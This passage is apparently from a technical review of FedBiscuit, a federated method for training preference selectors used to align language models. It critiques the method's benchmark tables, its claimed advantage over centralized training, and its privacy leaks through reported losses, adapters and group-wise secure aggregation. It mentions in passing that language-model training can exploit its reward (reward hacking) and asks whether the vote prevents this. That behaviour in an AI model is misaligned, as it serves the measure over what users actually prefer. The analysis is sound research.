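The choice of rule often made little difference. In one task, the model predicted what share of people gave each answer, and the reward measured the distance between the predicted and actual shares. A fairness index, on which 1 means that every country scores the same, was 0.98 or 0.99 there under all four rules. In another task, the model ranked the answers by popularity, and the reward was based on correct positions. The adaptive rule then had the highest average score, 0.61 against 0.58 for plain averaging, but its lowest country score was 0.45, against 0.47 for plain averaging. Srewa and colleagues recommend the adaptive rule, which did better on some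 other measures. They note that opinions in this survey may be relatively easy to reconcile, so clients with sharply opposed tastes would be a harder test.

FedBiscuit's closest equivalent to using the lowest score would be to keep only the pairs on which all selectors agree. No group would be outvoted, but the model would learn nothing from disputed pairs. Three independent selectors with 70% accuracy would agree on 37% of pairs, and 93% of those labels would be right. With the shared errors assumed earlier, they would agree on 60% of pairs, but only 79% of those labels would be right. Kohli observed the same problem with nine judges, who were right 90.9% of the time when they all agreed. Independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time.

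### The two benchmark tasks

The summarization task uses 92,858 choices between summaries of Reddit posts. Each of the 53 clients holds between 1 and 12,985 choices, all made by one of the labellers who met to reach a consensus. Auto-J tests the trained language models by comparing their summaries of 6,553 other posts with summaries written by people.

The question-answering task divides 260,814 choices among 200 clients, giving each an uneven mix of 18 Reddit topics. Because the clients differ mostly in subject, two selectors with little training on cooking can outvote the one trained on it most. The final test compares the language model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4's, using GPT-4-turbo as the judge and correcting for answer length. Wu and colleagues describe no length correction for summaries.

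The language models date from 2023 and 2024 and have 2 and 7 billion parameters, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each model won against human summaries.

| Selector built on | Method | Gemma-2B | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Raw model | 67.27 | 76.79 |
| None | FedAvg | 28.66 | 28.23 |
| None | FedDPO | 49.03 | 77.02 |
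| Qwen-2 (0.5B) | FedBis | 86.69 | 89.63 |
| Qwen-2 (0.5B) | FedBiscuit, U = 3 | 78.45 | 83.29 |
| Qwen-2 (0.5B) | FedBiscuit, U = 5 | 73.97 | 82.04 |
| Gemma (2B) | FedBis | 77.34 | 86.22 |
| Gemma (2B) | FedBiscuit, U = 3 | 83.81 | 91.32 |
| Gemma (2B) | FedBiscuit, U = 5 | 83.12 | 89.93 |
| LLaMA-2 (7B) | FedBis | 82.56 | 91.87 |
| LLaMA-2 (7B) | FedBiscuit, U = 3 | 81.90 | 90.84 |
| LLaMA-2 (7B) | FedBiscuit, U = 5 | 79.31 | 90.54 |

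Both methods clearly improve on the raw models, but voting doesn't consistently improve on a single selector. FedBis scores higher with the Qwen-2 and LLaMA-2 selectors, and FedBiscuit scores higher with Gemma. With LLaMA-2 selectors, FedBis and three-selector FedBiscuit differ by only about a point, and each score has a sampling error of roughly half a point. The other gaps are too large to be explained by the choice of test posts. In the first version, FedBiscuit scored higher when both the selector and the language model were LLaMA-2, by 80.65% to 71.35%, though that language model had different training before DPO.

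Wu and colleagues attribute FedBis's success to the labellers' consensus, which left little for grouping to correct. But the vote should reduce reward hacking even when clients agree, so this task comes closer than the other to testing the vote itself. Five selectors also did worse than three in every comparison, including a further one with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2 selector. If each additional vote made the labels more reliable, five should have done better.

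For question answering, all selectors used Gemma-2B. The table gives the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 in percent, with the stated error.

| Prompts labelled by the selectors | Method | Gemma-2B | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Raw model | 2.40 ± 0.16 | 4.80 ± 0.41 |
| None | FedAvg | 1.88 ± 0.12 | 3.93 ± 0.23 |
| None | FedDPO | 3.28 ± 0.23 | 4.98 ± 0.30 |
| Reddit, 2 responses each | FedBis | 3.85 ± 0.25 | 5.06 ± 0.30 |
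| Reddit, 2 responses each | FedBiscuit, U = 3 | 3.70 ± 0.24 | 5.04 ± 0.31 |
| Reddit, 2 responses each | FedBiscuit, U = 5 | 3.98 ± 0.24 | 5.42 ± 0.32 |
| Reddit, 4 responses each | FedBis | 3.66 ± 0.25 | 5.08 ± 0.31 |
| Reddit, 4 responses each | FedBiscuit, U = 3 | 4.14 ± 0.27 | 5.34 ± 0.32 |
| Reddit, 4 responses each | FedBiscuit, U = 5 | 3.80 ± 0.27 | 4.81 ± 0.28 |
| SafeRLHF, a public prompt set | FedBis | 4.58 ± 0.30 | 5.25 ± 0.32 |
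| SafeRLHF, a public prompt set | FedBiscuit, U = 3 | 4.03 ± 0.28 | 5.63 ± 0.34 |
| SafeRLHF, a public prompt set | FedBiscuit, U = 5 | 3.85 ± 0.27 | 5.42 ± 0.35 |

FedBis gets the best score for Gemma-2B, and FedBiscuit gets the best score for LLaMA-2-7B. FedBiscuit beats FedBis in seven of the twelve comparisons, and no gap in either direction reaches twice the combined error. Wu and colleagues conclude that FedBiscuit "excels" at question answering, which these numbers don't support. The gain over the raw model is clear for Gemma-2B, but for LLaMA-2-7B even the best result could be partly luck.

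The baseline results are harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues write that every baseline reduced the summarization win rate by at least 20%, but FedDPO left LLaMA-2-7B's about the same. They suggest that FedDPO did poorly because the clients' stored responses differ from the model's own. If so, question answering should have been at least as difficult, since its stored responses were written by Reddit users, while the stored summaries came from language models. Yet FedDPO improved Gemma-2B on question answering, so the mismatch can't be the whole explanation, though it may matter.

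### Less training for each selector

Each FedBiscuit selector receives much less training than the FedBis selector it is compared with. In question answering, the FedBis selector receives 5,000 client updates over 500 rounds. When FedBiscuit uses three selectors, each gets 500 updates during the warm-up and about 1,170 of the 3,500 that follow, or about 1,670 in all. With five selectors, each gets 500 during the warm-up and 500 afterwards, or 1,000 in all. The averaging rule also gives the later updates much less weight.

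This could explain why five selectors did worse than three at summarization, and it means the vote might do better with more training. Equal total effort is still a reasonable basis for comparison, since the clients have to do the work. One could measure the effect of the vote alone by training three selectors on randomly sampled clients, as in the warm-up, letting them vote without any grouping, and comparing them with one equally trained selector. Wu and colleagues don't report such a test, nor do they test their groups against random ones.

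They also don't show how the language model's quality changes during DPO. They trained each model for three epochs (passes through the labelled data), saved a checkpoint after each and reported the best one. If reward hacking made a model worse in the second or third epoch, the reported score would not reflect it. Scores after each epoch for both FedBis and FedBiscuit would show whether there was any reward hacking for the vote to prevent.

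## Comparison with RLHF on pooled data

The usual alternative to FedBiscuit is centralized training, which requires users to give their preference data to a server that trains on the combined data. Pooling should improve quality because every batch can mix choices from many clients. Wu and colleagues compared the quality of the two approaches once, in the first version of their paper, and reported in its abstract that FedBiscuit "even surpasses traditional centralized training".

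### The one direct comparison

The comparison used the summarization task, and both the selectors and the language model were based on LLaMA-2-7B. The language model had already been trained to imitate human-written summaries. Centralized training produced one selector from the pooled choices, FedBis produced one across the 53 clients, and FedBiscuit produced three. The table gives the best value each method reached within 500 rounds.

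| Measure | Centralized | FedBis | FedBiscuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human labels (%) | 73.10 | 70.44 | 70.52 |
| Best-of-n rating | 5.302 | 5.274 | 5.305 |
| Final rating | 5.688 | 5.661 | 5.703 |
| Win rate (%) | 78.89 | 71.35 | 80.65 |

Agreement is the share of pairs on which the selector picks the same summary as a human labeller. For the best-of-n rating, the selector picks the best of several summaries of a post, and Auto-J grades its pick. The last two measures test the language model after DPO. The model writes one summary per post, and Auto-J grades it (the final rating) and compares it with a summary written by a person (the win rate). Before DPO, the language model had a rating of 5.028 and a win rate of 29.71%.

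Training on pooled data beats FedBiscuit only on agreement with the labellers. Wu and colleagues explain that the pairs in this test resemble the training pairs, because the same language models wrote the summaries and the same labellers judged them. FedBiscuit scores slightly higher on new summaries, and they infer from this that a centrally trained selector generalizes poorly and tends to overfit.

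The table gives little support for the inference that pooling the data caused overfitting. FedBiscuit's lead in the best-of-n rating is 0.003, and the centralized selector beats FedBis by 0.028 on the same new summaries. FedBis also trains a single selector but never pools the data, so it should have scored higher than the centralized selector if pooling caused overfitting.

Agreement is also the only one of the four measures that uses human choices between summaries. The others depend on Auto-J, whose judgments may not match the clients' preferences. FedBiscuit is meant to learn what clients prefer, so a loss of 2.6 points in agreement matters. A better test of generalization would have the labellers compare new summaries from the two trained language models.

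Part of the gap in agreement may come from how the two methods weight labellers. One labeller made 14% of the choices in the pooled data. If federated training gives all 53 clients equal weight, that labeller's share falls to 1.9%. A test set with the same mix of labellers as the pool would then favour the centralized selector, even if both methods learned equally well.

### One selector against three

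FedBiscuit uses three selectors that vote, while the centralized baseline uses one, so comparing them mixes the effect of federated training with the effect of using several selectors. When each side has one selector, the one trained on pooled data beats FedBis on all four measures, with a win rate 7.5 points higher. Going from one federated selector to three adds 9.3 points to the win rate, which puts FedBiscuit ahead of the centralized baseline.

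The comparison lacks a control with a group of selectors trained on pooled data. Centralized training would match FedBiscuit if voting added just 1.8 points, about a fifth of FedBiscuit's gain over FedBis. Each centralized selector could also train on all the choices, whereas FedBiscuit divides the clients among its selectors after the warm-up. The table therefore shows that three federated selectors can match one centralized selector in this task, but not that federated training is better.

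Kim and colleagues tested a baseline close to the missing control. It trains one model per preference group on pooled data, and they describe FedBiscuit as its "federated counterpart". The baseline had higher accuracy in their tests, but this doesn't show how well a vote among models trained on pooled data would do, because the baseline takes the groups as given instead of discovering them, and each client uses its own group's model instead of a vote.

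Wu and colleagues report no repeated runs, so FedBiscuit's 1.8-point lead might come from variation between training runs. Sampling error probably doesn't explain it if the first version of the paper used as many test posts as the ICLR version. FedBis and FedBiscuit differ by only 0.042 in final rating but by 9.3 points in win rate, so small changes in the summaries can evidently move the win rate a lot.

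The ICLR version adds to this doubt. FedBiscuit's lead over centralized training depended on its large gain over FedBis, and the ICLR experiments did not reproduce that gain with the same LLaMA-2 models, although several settings had changed.

Reporting each method's best value probably favours centralized training. Its best-of-n rating peaked and then fell, as FedBis's did, and an operator would need an outside measure of quality to know when to stop. FedBiscuit's rating had not yet peaked, so its lead might have grown with more training.

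It is harder to tell whether the centralized selector received a comparable amount of training. In the federated runs, five clients per round each trained for 30 steps on batches of 16, for a total of 1.2 million training entries over 500 rounds. The appendix lists no separate settings for centralized training. If each centralized round also consisted of 30 steps on batches of 16, the selector would have been trained on only 240,000 entries.

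*Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (2026) trained a small language model on 120 preference pairs from each of five clients. Centralized DPO had the highest loss throughout, and its loss never settled, which the paper links to its batches of only four pairs. Its accuracy was still about 80%, close to federated DPO's 82%, but both figures were measured on training pairs. Larger batches might have removed much of federated training's apparent advantage.

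Even without a vote, however, federated training can do better than pooled training. *PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) used FedAvg to train one preference predictor across groups of users. The predictor converged 46% faster than its centralized counterpart and had a 4% better alignment score, with nearly the same fairness between groups. Kim also found that a single federated model, once clients had personalized it, beat one trained on pooled data. FedBiscuit's result is therefore plausible, but these studies used other tasks and measures and don't supply the missing control.

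Wu and colleagues compared their method with centralized training only on summarization. The first version's question-answering experiment had no centralized baseline, and FedBis scored higher than FedBiscuit in it, by 4.140 to 4.094 with two responses per prompt and by 4.113 to 3.830 with four. They attribute this to short training, since each of FedBiscuit's selectors was trained for only about 100 of the 200 rounds. The ICLR version omits the claim about centralized training and reports no centralized results, so it gives no estimate of how much quality an operator loses by leaving the data on users' devices.

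### What leaves the device

Centralized training gives the server each client's prompts, responses and choices. In FedBiscuit, these stay on the client's device, and the server receives trained adapters and the losses that clients report at each regrouping. With 5 of 53 clients sampled per round, an average client sends an adapter about 47 times in 500 rounds. In the ICLR summarization task, each client reports 21 losses, one for each of three selectors at each of seven regroupings. The resulting groups show the server which clients have similar preferences.

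A client's reported loss can reveal its choice if the server knows the text. Suppose the client's validation data contains a single choice between responses A and B, and a selector gives A a probability of 0.8 regardless of their order. A loss of 0.22 then means the client preferred A, and a loss of 1.61 means it preferred B. Averaging the loss over many choices hides each one better, but the server receives new averages from changed selectors at every regrouping.

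In some applications, it is realistic to assume that the text is known. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* that the Reddit posts in the summarization data are public and that language models wrote the summaries. The sensitive part is which summary a person preferred. On political or ethical questions, such choices could expose a person's beliefs or group membership. In private conversations, the prompts are sensitive too.

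The adapters may reveal both text and choices. *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2025) reviews attacks that recover training data from model updates, and finds that sending updates instead of data fails to protect privacy in many settings. Some attacks need only an honest-but-curious server, which follows the agreed procedure but analyses whatever it receives. A malicious server can extract more by altering the model or the training.

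Recent work extends these attacks to language models. *SOMP* (2026) reconstructs training text from gradients (the directions in which training would change the weights), even when the gradients combine several texts. LoRA doesn't remove the risk. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) describes how a malicious server can recover private data from the adapters' gradients by tampering with the pretrained model.

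There are also two reasons to expect less leakage from FedBiscuit. *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (2026) notes that freezing most of a model gives less material to attacks that try to detect whether a given text was in the training data. A FedBiscuit client also trains for 30 steps before it sends anything, which hides the intermediate states from the server, as Zhao and colleagues observe of FedAvg in general. Neither is a guarantee, and Wu and colleagues did not try to recover data from their selectors.

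One known leak in federated learning would reveal little about a client's choices. Suliman, Leith and Halimi experimented with a next-word predictor like the one in Google's Gboard keyboard in *Re-evaluating the Privacy Benefit of Federated Learning*. Updates to its last layer reveal which outputs were correct, which for a keyboard are the words the user typed. A selector's correct outputs are only "A" and "B", and because every pair appears in both orders, each letter is correct exactly half the time. To learn a client's choices, the server would have to match each letter to its input.

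Clients can also send less information to the server. In *MoR*, the method of *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (2026), clients of a vision-language model keep their reward models on their devices. During the final training, selected clients send only scores for responses. The server also receives small updates to a router, which combines the reward models. An attack that used the scores to detect training examples did little better than chance, and attempts to reconstruct images from the router updates produced poor copies. But the server can still infer a client's preferences from its scores without recovering any training data. MoR also requires clients to take part in the language model's training, whereas FedBiscuit doesn't need them once the selectors are ready.

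### Why grouping weakens secure aggregation

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that gives the server the sum of the clients' updates without revealing the individual updates. Suppose one client has the number 3 and another has 5. They agree on a secret number, say 40, which the first adds and the second subtracts. The server receives 43 and −35, from which it can recover only the total, 8. In practice, clients mask every number in an update this way.

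Wu and colleagues recommend secure aggregation in the ICLR version but do not test it. It suits FedBis, where the server needs only one weighted sum per round. FedBiscuit needs a separate sum for each group, and if a group has only one client, the sum reveals that client's update to the server.

With the summarization settings, a sampled client would often be alone in its group. If the 53 clients are divided into groups of 18, 18 and 17 and the server samples five at random, 75.5% of possible samples split 4–1–0, 3–1–1 or 2–2–1 among the groups, leaving at least one client alone. The average client takes part in about 33 of the 350 rounds after the warm-up and would be alone in about 7 of them. With 10 of 200 clients sampled, as in question answering, about one round in four would expose at least one client.

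The server could avoid this by skipping any group with too few sampled clients, or by sampling a fixed number from each. Sampling two clients from each of three groups would require six per round instead of five, and a sum over two clients gives little protection if the server controls one of them. Suliman and colleagues stress that clients have to trust the server to select enough real participants and not to add fake ones. FedBiscuit clients would also have to trust the server to form the groups honestly.

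Summing the updates also doesn't hide the losses, because the server needs each client's losses to assign it to a group. *EBS-CFL* (2025) warns that group membership can leak private information, and proposes a form of secure aggregation that hides both the updates and the groups from the server. Using it in FedBiscuit would require a new way to keep the groups equal in size, since the server currently does this by comparing clients' losses.

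### Privacy guarantees with and without federation

Secure aggregation limits what the server sees during training, but the finished selector can still contain traces of one person's data. Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the result. Jiang and colleagues give the standard definition. A randomized procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set O of possible outputs,

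Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, adding or changing one record cannot make any outcome more than 2.7 times as likely. With ε = 7, the limit is about 1,100 times. Developers usually achieve the guarantee by limiting how much each record can contribute and adding random noise. The definition of a record matters a great deal, because protecting one choice is much easier than protecting everything a client contributes.

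Neither version of FedBiscuit specifies differential privacy. Adding it would probably reduce quality, particularly with only 53 clients. In tests of federated training with secure aggregation and noise, *POPri* (2025) needed nearly six times as much noise for ε = 1 as for ε = 7. Repeated releases also weaken the guarantee. 47 adapters with ε = 0.1 each could bring a client's total ε to 4.7 by simple addition, although more careful accounting can give a lower figure.

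FedBiscuit's two stages would make a differential privacy guarantee easier to add. Only the selectors learn from clients' data, and further processing of a differentially private result cannot weaken its guarantee. If selector training were differentially private, including the reported losses, the guarantee would also cover the labels and the final language model. In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, Cho and Sun (2026) use the same idea for ordinary RLHF. They apply differential privacy only while training the reward model, and report better alignment than existing private methods across several levels of privacy.

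Cho and Sun trained with formal privacy guarantees without using federated learning, so pooled training can have them too. When the text is public, users could also randomize their choices before sending them. Reporting the true preference with probability 73.1% and the opposite one otherwise gives ε = 1 for each choice. The server could then never be certain what a user preferred on a given pair. FedBiscuit as published doesn't guarantee this. Randomizing makes the labels noisy, though, which Jiang and colleagues say biases DPO and makes the language model worse. Their method, PrivDPO, avoids this bias by randomizing the training loss instead, but whoever trains the model still sees the real choices.

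Suliman and colleagues question whether federated learning adds much privacy if users have to trust the server anyway. A trusted server could instead hold the raw data in memory, train on them and delete them immediately. This argument is strongest when the server is malicious, because it can then get around many of the protections. If the server is honest, leaving the data on the devices still prevents a later break-in at the server from exposing a stored collection of conversations. Leaving the data there may also be the only lawful option because, as Kim points out, data-protection rules and limits on transfers between jurisdictions often prevent organizations from pooling preference data.
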